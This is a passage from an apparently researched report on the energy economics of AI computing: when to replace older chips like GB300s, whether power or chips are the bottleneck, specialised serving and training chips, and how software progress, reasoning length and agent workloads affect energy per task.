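Parameter data is the model's size divided by the number of requests in the batch, and cache data is the KV cache that the chip reads and writes for one token. For Llama 3 70B with 128 requests of 8,000 tokens each, parameter data is about 1.1 gigabytes and cache data is about 2.6 gigabytes. Time is the decode duration divided by the number of tokens generated.

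Niu and colleagues fitted the constants a, b, c and p separately for each combination of model and hardware. They then tested the formula on 374 further runs of three models on Hopper and Blackwell chips. Its estimates of the average energy for each setting were within 3.73% of the measured values. The formula requires fitted constants and a measured decode time, so it can't predict the efficiency of an untested chip.

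## When are older or specialised chips worth powering?

An old chip is usually worth powering if its owner can get more electricity for new chips, and often worth replacing if not. When power is scarce, an old chip uses watts that a newer one could use to produce more, but if the shortage is of chips or money, switching the old one off only loses output. At July 2026 costs, and with the assumptions below, an operator who can get more power is better off keeping Nvidia's GB300s running unless Rubins produce at least 3.8 times as much per megawatt. If the power supply is fixed, replacing the GB300s is worthwhile once Rubins produce about 1.7 times as much.

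### The replacement calculation

Ibarra and colleagues put the hourly cost of owning and running a chip, including the purchase price, electricity and the data centre, at $1.84 for a GB200, $2.36 for a GB300 and $3.57 for a Rubin. SemiAnalysis puts site power per chip at 1.87, 2.12 and 3.36 kilowatts, so a megawatt of chips costs $984, $1,113 and $1,063 an hour, respectively. These costs are so close that the choice of chip for an empty site depends largely on output per megawatt.

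The owner of a site full of GB300s has already paid for the chips, so only their running costs matter. Ibarra and colleagues do not separate running costs from the purchase cost. Suppose a megawatt costs $280 an hour to run, with $80 for electricity and $200 for the building, cooling and upkeep. That is a quarter of the GB300's total cost. For Rubins, it leaves $783 an hour for the purchase.

An operator who can get more power can put Rubins in a new site and leave the GB300s running. The GB300s are worth keeping as long as running them costs less per token than buying and running Rubins:

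$280 ÷ GB300 output < $1,063 ÷ Rubin output

This holds until Rubins yield 3.8 times as much per megawatt as GB300s (1,063 ÷ 280). Ibarra and colleagues found a gain of about 2 times at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about 4 times near 200. The GB300s are therefore still worth running for ordinary service, but for fast service the two options cost about the same.

An operator with no prospect of more power has to choose between the two chips for the same megawatt. Rubins cost $783 an hour more, so the extra tokens have to earn at least that. If tokens sell for their full cost on a GB300, a megawatt of GB300s earns $1,113 an hour, and the break-even gain is

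1 + 783 ÷ 1,113 = 1.7

A twofold gain per megawatt would bring in another $1,113 an hour at a cost of $783 an hour. For training, replacement rarely pays, because Rubin delivered only about 1.2 times the GB300's performance per megawatt on its best MLPerf task. At that ratio, the work would have to be worth 3.5 times its full cost on GB300s for replacement to break even.

The assumed running cost matters much more when extra power is available:

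| Running cost ($ per megawatt-hour) | Break-even gain, more power available | Break-even gain, fixed power |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| 280 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 420 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

With fixed power, the price of tokens matters more. If it halved, the break-even gain would rise from 1.7 to 2.4.

If the operator has spare power but cannot buy enough new chips, the GB300s are worth running as long as their tokens sell for more than the running cost, which is a quarter of their full cost. If the operator has new chips in storage and lacks only the power to run them, it has already paid for both kinds. The new chips are then the better use of the power if their gain per megawatt covers the cost of installing them.

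The same method gives different answers for older chips, depending on the work. Running costs make up 28% of the GB200's total cost, so a Rubin would have to be 3.5 times cheaper per token to justify switching a GB200 off when more power is available. Ibarra and colleagues found the Rubin about 1.5 times cheaper at up to 100 tokens per second per user and 3 times cheaper between 200 and 250, so the GB200s are worth keeping at all these speeds.

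A GB200 would have to yield 3.5 times as much per megawatt as an H100 to be worth powering instead. When serving DeepSeek R1 at 54 tokens per second per user, it yields 8.4 times as much, so H100s are no longer worth running for that job. On the mostly smaller models that Chung and colleagues tested, the B200's median yield was only 1.5 times the H100's, so H100s are still worth running for such work.

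These sums leave out the output lost while technicians swap the racks and the cost of adapting an older hall to liquid-cooled racks that draw up to 230 kilowatts. They also leave out the resale value of the old chips, which makes replacement more attractive.

### Is power really the bottleneck?

Experts disagree about whether operators can get more power. Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky argues in more detail that decades of flat US electricity generation are weak evidence that supply cannot grow, because demand has been flat too and inflation-adjusted prices have barely changed since the early 2000s.

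AI companies could also absorb higher electricity prices. In the example above, electricity accounts for $80 of the $1,063 that a megawatt of Rubins costs per hour, so doubling its price would raise the cost of a token by less than 8%. The grid also has spare capacity outside peak hours. Ostrovsky writes that it could free up 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. By comparison, US AI data centres might need 100 gigawatts by 2030. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

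Large buyers describe a shortage of power and of buildings that can supply it to chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company lacked "warm shells", buildings ready to house and power chips, and TechRadar quotes him as having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure calls power a binding constraint alongside chip supply (Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*). *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes "speed-to-power", or how fast a site can get electricity for its chips, its central principle.

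The magazine Works in Progress calls electricity the primary bottleneck but blames slow grid connections rather than a shortage of energy. Ostrovsky also accepts that grid connections have held companies back. The two sides mainly disagree about how quickly buyers can bypass the connection queue.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the largest buyers can do so, at least in part. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft had contracted for over 5 gigawatts of on-site generation so far that year, and that Google was installing 930 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines at one campus. Contracted plants supply no power until they are built, and smaller companies may not be able to get equipment on the same terms.

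Chips are scarce too. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, chip manufacturer TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and customers were still asking for more. A large company planning several years ahead can therefore reasonably use the 3.8-fold threshold. At a single site waiting for a bigger connection, the 1.7-fold threshold applies until the power arrives, while any gain is enough for chips already in storage, as in Nadella's case.

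### Which work suits older chips

Older chips compare best with newer ones on work that needs neither quick replies nor much memory. In batch jobs, such as labelling documents or generating training data overnight, no user is waiting, so the operator can process many requests at once and let each run slowly. Rubin's lead over the GB300 is smallest under those conditions. Small models also suit older chips because they leave room in memory for many requests, and a model that fits in one server does not need the fast network of a 72-chip rack.

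Long agent sessions are a poor match for older chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's GB200s and GB300s, running a trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2.6, could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. Output falls 40-fold when the input is 16 times as long. Older chips with less memory would run out of room for caches sooner.

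Epoch AI also estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while serving capacity grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it relies on proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes. If the gap persists, Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Both changes would make older chips more worthwhile to run, since higher prices would cover their running costs and smaller models would fit in their memory.

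### Reinforcement learning puts serving inside training

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts. It repeats four steps:

1. The model generates many answers to a set of problems.
2. A program or a second model scores them.
3. The training chips adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The system copies the new parameters to the chips that generate answers.

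The first step is ordinary serving, with the same prefill and decode. Cunningham (2026) writes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time on this step rather than on updating parameters.

On a B200, generating a token of a long science answer with Qwen 3 32B takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, but about twice as much energy if the training is well tuned. If the model trains once on every token it generates, generation uses about two-thirds of the total energy. If the system discards half the answers before training, that share rises to about 80%.

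Generation is also easy to move to other chips, because each copy of the model works independently. The main data to send is the updated model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters is 1.6 terabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can send in 32 seconds. An operator could generate answers on older chips at another site, or on serving chips during quiet hours. The older chips still have to generate answers fast enough, or the training chips will either sit idle or train the model on answers from an outdated version.

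The previous chip generation can apparently do this work efficiently, since GB300s roughly matched Rubins per rated watt in MLPerf's reinforcement-learning test.

A lab's "training" chips may therefore spend much of their time on decode. Estimates that apply one utilisation figure to all of the lab's training will overstate how much arithmetic the chips do during reinforcement learning.

### How labs divide their chips

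The clearest public evidence comes from China, where labs have both Nvidia chips and less capable Huawei ones. In a leaked transcript from July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham estimates that these chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4 model. Paying customers appear to use 3 to 10 trillion a day. The Huawei chips could plausibly handle most of that demand and much of the reinforcement learning.

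Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that ByteDance and Tencent plan to divide their chips the same way. Software is one reason for this. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

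These labs are dividing work between stronger and weaker chips rather than between new and old ones, but the same reasoning supports using older chips for serving. There is much less public evidence on how US labs use their older Nvidia chips and TPUs.

### Chips built for one task

Chip designers now follow the same division, making some chips with fast arithmetic for training or prefill and others with fast memory for decode. The table compares the main examples with Rubin, which handles every task. The per-chip figures for the Groq 3, and for the TPU 8t's arithmetic and memory, are system totals divided by the number of chips.

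| Chip | Main task | Peak FP4 (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | Training | 12.6 | About 210 | 6.5 | "Coming soon" in November 2026 |
| Google TPU 8i | Serving, reinforcement learning | – | 288 | 8.6 | "Coming soon" in November 2026 |
| Huawei 950PR | Prefill | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | In production since early 2026 |
| Huawei 950DT | Decode | 2 | 144 | 4 | Planned for late 2026 |
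| Nvidia Groq 3 | Decode | – | 0.5 | 156 | In full production since August 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin | All | 35 | 288 | 22 | In production |

Google announced its two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for serving, in April 2026. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the 8t as having six stacks of memory and the 8i as having eight, because serving needs more memory for each unit of arithmetic. NAND Research gives the 8i 1.3 times the 8t's bandwidth. The 8i's network also shortens the wait for each token, because data crosses at most 7 links between any two chips in a group, compared with 16 in Google's previous layout.

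The 8t instead trades memory bandwidth for computing performance. Tom's Hardware reports that it has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than its predecessor, Ironwood, while Google says a full group of 8t chips has nearly three times the computing performance. At FP4, a conventional model would need a batch of about 480 requests to keep an 8t's arithmetic units busy during decode, compared with about 400 for Rubin.

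Vahdat says both chips deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt and can run either training or serving. An owner whose needs change would therefore lose some efficiency but could still use the chips. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as "coming soon", along with two newly announced variants. Ironwood, which handles both training and serving, was the newest generally available TPU.

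Huawei's split has more to do with a shortage of memory. The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die, but Epoch AI believes the 950PR has a slower and more plentiful type of memory, similar to the kind in phones and laptops. That would let Huawei save its high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT. The slower memory matters little in prefill, but in decode at FP4 a conventional model would have to serve about 310 requests at once to use the 950PR's full arithmetic speed, compared with 125 on the 950DT.

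In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that favoured arithmetic over memory bandwidth. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, called it a "game changer" and argued that splitting prefill from decode needs specialised hardware to reach its full potential. Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) reported that Nvidia had shelved the chip by March 2026. ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia never officially cancelled it but shifted its focus to decode.

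The decode part is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that keep data in very fast on-chip memory. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that it was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt it. 3DTested puts the rack's combined bandwidth at 40,000 terabytes per second, 25 times that of a Rubin rack, but it has only 128 gigabytes of memory, less than a hundredth of a Rubin rack's. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1,490 gigabytes, so holding them would take 12 racks. Nvidia therefore pairs the racks with Rubins, which process the context and share the work of each layer.

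Nvidia claims that the pair delivers 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a Blackwell rack on trillion-parameter models, at a target price of $45 per million tokens. That is more than ten times the price Ibarra and colleagues calculate for Rubin running DeepSeek R1 at 350 tokens per second per user. The claim therefore seems to apply to very fast premium service, where Blackwell can serve few users. Nvidia's published benchmark does not test the claim for trillion-parameter models, because it used Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to fit in a single LPX rack.

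### CloudMatrix 384: weaker chips with ample power

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. It connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate that it has almost twice the BF16 speed of a GB200 rack with 72 chips, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory. It also draws 4.1 times as much power. Relative to the GB200 rack, the power it needs is:

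| For the same | Power, CloudMatrix ÷ GB200 rack |
|---|---|
| BF16 FLOP/s | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.9 |
| Memory capacity | 1.2 |

Most of the gap in arithmetic comes from the chips. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 752 trillion FLOP/s and 700 watts, or 1.07 trillion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 2.08 trillion for the GB200. That difference accounts for a factor of 1.9, and the rest of the system, including 6,912 optical transceivers that link the chips, accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3.

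On specifications alone, the penalty should be smaller in decode, which depends on memory, than in training. Cunningham reaches the same conclusion from a model of whole systems. In that model, one GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends in serving but eight to ten in training, where communication delays and failures reduce the Ascends' performance more. Cunningham's figure of 23 megawatts for 16,000 Ascends is 1.44 kilowatts per chip, compared with 2.12 for a GB300. For the same output, the Ascends would need 2 to 3.4 times as much power in serving and 5.4 to 6.8 times as much in training. The 23 megawatts may exclude cooling, in which case both gaps are larger.

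Newer Huawei chips may close the gap in serving. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300, and about a third as much as the 910C. This estimate is modelled, and there is little public information about the chip, so it still needs to be checked against measurements.

Patel and colleagues argue that China can accept the extra power use because it is short of advanced chips rather than electricity. Since 2011, China has added as much generating capacity as the US grid has in total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Switching off an inefficient Ascend chip would therefore usually mean losing its output.

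Even in training, the extra electricity that older chips use can cost little compared with the chips themselves. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham infers that they were similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B and estimates that the run took 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.7 million chip-days. At 400 watts per chip, that is 16.3 gigawatt-hours, not counting the rest of the site. H100s working as efficiently as in SemiAnalysis's GPT-3 test would have needed about 3.7 gigawatt-hours. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the difference costs about $1 million. Blablová and Rahman report a price of $16,000 per Ascend 910B, so 50,000 of them would cost $800 million.

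## How much capability does a unit of computing buy?

With twice the power, a site can answer about twice as many requests at the same quality, or train a slightly better model. Better software has probably raised capability per joule faster than better chips have. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold a year, while the best chips' peak performance per watt has risen about 40% a year. Much of the saving has gone into harder work, such as coding agents, which can process more than a thousand times as many tokens per task as a chatbot does in a conversation.

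### Doubling the power

The hypothetical 100-megawatt site described earlier could answer 120,000 chatbot messages per second or finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 24 days. With 200 megawatts and twice as many of the same chips, it could answer 240,000 messages per second, because each copy of the model works independently. Alternatively, it could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 24 days, but the resulting model would not be twice as good.

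Scaling laws describe how training compute affects a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. In a simple form,

loss = floor + k ÷ (training compute)ᵃ

The floor is the loss that remains however much compute developers use. They find k and a by fitting the curve to many training runs. If a is 0.15, each doubling of compute cuts the remaining loss above the floor by 10%, so halving that loss takes about 100 times the original compute. The site would need 10 gigawatts to supply that much compute in 24 days.

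Loss is hard to relate to useful skills. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough conversion. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and the compute for frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If better software had the same effect as another tenfold increase in compute, then

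14 points ÷ log₂(5 × 10) = 2.5 points per doubling

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the two leading models in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 166 and 164. A doubling would be worth 4.2 points if software contributed a factor of 2 instead of 10, and 1.8 points if it contributed a factor of 50. Compute may also have grown less than fivefold since 2024. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

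A larger training run usually produces a larger model, which takes more energy to serve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule that parameters grow with the square root of training compute. Under this rule, doubling the compute makes the model 1.4 times as large, so a site can generate about 30% fewer tokens with it.

An operator can also use extra serving power to improve answers, by letting the model think for longer or try several times. Gundlach and colleagues note that benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of serving compute until they approach the maximum. Using more power to improve answers therefore has diminishing returns, as in training. Serving output is proportional to power only if the operator wants more answers of the same quality.

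### Better software for training

Epoch AI defines software progress as the reduction in training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. If utilisation stays the same, the energy needed falls in proportion.

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) reviews estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. One common method is to choose a capability level and track the smallest training run that reaches it. Few models qualify at each level, so the results vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, and describes the method as "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually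 be 60× per Year* uses a different capability index and a weighted average across levels.

Other researchers fit a statistical model to data on compute, release dates and scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated progress at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Such models depend heavily on their assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

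Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. Ho reports that the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same loss at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A lab that kept the same algorithm but trained with more compute would therefore appear to make software progress. The experiments imply an improvement of 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, but this estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude and excludes gains from better data.

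Data could account for much of the rest. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. But someone must first use energy to train the teacher.

Even at the low end of Ho's range, software improvements halve the energy needed to reach a given capability each year, while chip efficiency gains of 40% a year cut it by about 30%. A forecast that holds software constant will therefore miss most of the improvement in what a megawatt can train.

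### Accuracy per watt

For serving, *Intelligence per Watt* provides the most direct attempt to separate the contributions of models and chips. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI defined two ratios:

accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power

accuracy per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per query

The researchers tested more than 20 small models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on eight kinds of chip. The roughly one million queries were mostly real chatbot conversations and reasoning problems, but included about 38,000 questions from two knowledge tests. If a question had a known answer, the model's answer had to match it to count as correct. For conversations, a judging model decided whether the small model's reply was at least as good as a much larger model's.

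The group then compared the best small model and the best local chip of each year. The last column divides accuracy by accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model | Chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per kilowatt | Implied power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.79 | 293 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 1.80 | 271 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS 120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 4.18 | 171 |

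Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, and the group attributes a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to chips. The model factor is the rise in accuracy (71.3 ÷ 23.2), and the chip factor is the fall in power (293 ÷ 171). Accuracy per watt doesn't account for speed, so a chip that took ten times as long to answer at the same power would score the same.

Accuracy per joule, which does account for speed, rose 18-fold. The group again attributes a factor of 3.1 to models, and it attributes the remaining factor of 5.9 to chips. The chip factor seems to include the whole fall in energy per query, including any part that came from models doing less arithmetic per token.

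Both ratios also understate progress on difficult work. Accuracy that starts at 23.2% can rise at most 4.3-fold, however capable models become. Problems that no earlier model could solve count no more than easier ones.

Accuracy per joule is the better guide for a data centre, but the absolute values do not apply there because they were measured on chips processing one query at a time. In a separate test on data-centre chips, processing 64 queries together raised accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold.

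### Google's median prompt

Google has published measurements from a commercial service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, or 864 joules. They measured power at the machines' power supplies, then divided each model's total energy by its number of prompts:

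| Component | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 |

The figure leaves out training and users' own devices. Counting only the accelerators in Google's most efficient data centres, as a typical benchmark would, gives 0.10 watt-hours.

A year earlier, the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy, or about 8 watt-hours. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of its machines, which multiply to about 33, allowing for rounding. The model improvements include mixtures of experts, smaller number formats, distilled models and methods that generate several tokens per step.

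The 33-fold reduction is in the energy of the median prompt, not necessarily of every prompt. Elsworth and colleagues rank Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, find the model that handles the middle prompt, and report that model's average. This figure can change sharply when traffic moves between models. Suppose a small model uses 0.24 watt-hours per prompt and handles 49% of prompts, while a large one uses 2.4 watt-hours and handles the rest. If another 2% of prompts moved to the small model, the median would fall tenfold but the average would fall by only 3%. Google chose the median because a few very long prompts can distort an average, but a site's power depends on the average.

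The comparison also doesn't hold quality constant. Google may have improved its answers over the year, in which case capability per joule rose more than 33-fold, or it may have moved easy prompts to weaker models. Meanwhile, Google's total electricity use rose by 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, according to Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026).

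### Why falling prices are a weak guide to energy

Most AI companies publish prices but not energy use. Gundlach and colleagues combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Counting the tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but use so many tokens that each answer is expensive. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but this figure doesn't account for any increase in tokens per answer.

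Prices can fall without any saving in energy, because companies accept lower profit margins when competition increases. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden price drop among closed models with middling science scores, but no matching drop among open models, which any company can serve. Electricity was only a small part of the cost in the replacement example above, so prices depend much more on what chips cost than on how much power they draw. A provider can also lower its price by serving each user more slowly, which saves energy but makes the service worse.

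Gundlach and colleagues isolated technical progress by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They found an improvement of about 3 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their estimate for the science test as 3.22 times, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. If that gain reflects less computing per answer, and the energy chips use for the same computing falls 1.4-fold each year, the energy for a fixed task falls about 4.5-fold a year. Counting only the uncertainty in that confidence interval, the range is 2.2- to 9.5-fold.

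Gundlach and colleagues point out that their result resembles the factor of 3.1 in *Intelligence per Watt*, but the similarity is a coincidence. The 3.1 covers two years, which is a factor of about 1.8 a year, and it measures the rise in accuracy rather than the fall in cost at fixed accuracy.

The rate also depends on the difficulty of the task. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so a single rate would be wrong for much of a site's work.

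### More tokens per task

Lower costs let developers run larger models and let users attempt harder tasks. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes that a tenfold fall in serving cost lets a user run a model ten times as large for the same money. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks nevertheless rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and produced longer reasoning. If that cost had stayed fixed, scores on science benchmarks would have improved about half as fast.

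Longer reasoning uses more energy because it generates more tokens and because longer answers mean smaller batches, which raise the energy per token. Chung and colleagues compared science questions answered with reasoning to ordinary conversation on B200s. Averaged across models, a science answer took 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules, while a conversational reply took 717 tokens and 184 joules. The science answer used about 10 times as many tokens and 25 times as much energy.

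Agents add a lot of input. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On average, a problem took 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem. Most of these tokens were input repeated from earlier steps.

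The extra tokens often achieved little. On any one problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap remained on problems that every model solved.

Processing a thousand times as many tokens takes less than a thousand times as much energy, because most of the input comes from the KV cache. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks. The logs contain 993 million tokens across 752 requests for work, each of which could involve many model calls. Cached input made up 94.8% of the tokens and output 0.4%, so the model read about 260 cached tokens for each one it generated.

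They put the energy at about 250 kilowatt-hours, or 330 watt-hours per request. EcoLogits, a public estimator that ignores input, gives 10 kilowatt-hours for the same work. Nobody has checked either method against metered energy use for such long contexts. The larger estimate assumes conventional attention, which reads the whole cache for every new token, while the sparse and compressed methods described earlier would read less.

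Over the ten weeks, 250 kilowatt-hours averages about 150 watts. At that rate, a megawatt could support 6,700 such engineers, compared with 168,000 by the EcoLogits estimate. Both numbers are too high for a real service, because the site would need spare capacity to meet demand during working hours. The engineer could have avoided much of the reading by starting each task in a new session instead of adding tasks to long ones, which would have cut the 250 kilowatt-hour estimate by about 60%.

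*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the energy use of a whole server with two of Nvidia's workstation-class Blackwell chips. The server ran Qwen3.8 27B on 50 SWE-bench problems and two sets of mathematics problems, one request at a time. The table compares these results with the others and gives the energy for each attempt, whether or not the answer was right.

| Task | Output tokens | Watt-hours | What the figure covers |
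|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational reply (Chung) | 717 | 0.05 | Chips, full batches |
| Median Gemini prompt (Elsworth) | – | 0.24 | Whole site, live service |
| Science question (Chung) | 6,988 | 1.3 | Chips, full batches |
| MATH-500 problem (Luo) | 1,800 | 15 | Server, one request |
| AIME problem (Luo) | 10,506 | 87 | Server, one request |
| Claude Code request (Vartziotis) | 4,800 | 330 | Whole site, modelled |
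| SWE-bench problem (Luo) | 51,000 | 830 | Server, one request |

An estimate of 830 watt-hours would be far too high for a busy data centre. Luo and colleagues' agent used 58 joules per output token, 63 times as much as the same server needed when handling many conversations at once. The server had no other requests to process, so its chips sat nearly idle while the agent ran tests and other tools. At the rate for conversations, 51,000 tokens would take 13 watt-hours. A commercial service would need more, because an agent's context is much longer than a conversation's. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) also finds that energy use generally rises with the complexity of the agent set-up.

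### Training more or thinking longer

Developers can often reach the same score by training a model more or by letting it think for longer. Training uses energy once, while longer thinking uses it on every task:

total energy = training energy + number of tasks × energy per task

The philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, to compare the gains from more thinking with those from more reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), 100 times as much thinking raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain was roughly half the first, Ord concluded that matching 100 times as much thinking would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

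Suppose the original reinforcement learning used one gigawatt-hour and each question takes one watt-hour. Thinking 100 times as long adds 99 watt-hours per question. Using 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead adds about 10 terawatt-hours, so it would save energy only after about 100 billion questions. If reinforcement learning were twice as effective as Ord estimates, so that 100 times as much was enough, the break-even point would fall to one billion questions.

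Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Training methods have probably improved since, and in one study of smaller runs, a better method more than doubled the gain from each increase in compute. The two options are also not full substitutes, because reinforcement learning lets models solve some problems that no amount of thinking could solve before, partly by teaching them to use longer outputs well.

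### A small model with many tokens or a large one with few

For a task that either model can solve, the earlier formula for energy per completed task comes down to three numbers if tools use little energy:

energy per solved task = energy per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Chung and colleagues report the energy per token for two Qwen models answering science questions. The smaller model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and uses about 0.088 joules per token. The larger has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, and its FP8 version uses about 0.4 joules per token. The token counts and success rates below are hypothetical.

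| | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Joules per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, small model | 3,000 | 90% | 290 |
| Easy task, large model | 2,000 | 95% | 840 |
| Hard task, small model | 40,000 | 40% | 8,800 |
| Hard task, large model | 10,000 | 80% | 5,000 |

The small model needs about a third as much energy for the easy task but 1.8 times as much for the hard one. At equal success rates, it can use up to 4.5 times as many tokens before it loses its energy advantage. If it succeeds half as often, the limit falls to 2.3 times. The formula assumes that failed attempts can be repeated and that a reliable check detects success. Without such a check, the small model's wrong answers have consequences that the energy figures don't include.

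In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 therefore used less energy unless it needed more than 8.6 times as much per token. The total cost fell about threefold, so each token cost roughly three times as much. If energy per token rose by the same factor, energy per solved problem also fell about threefold in eight months.

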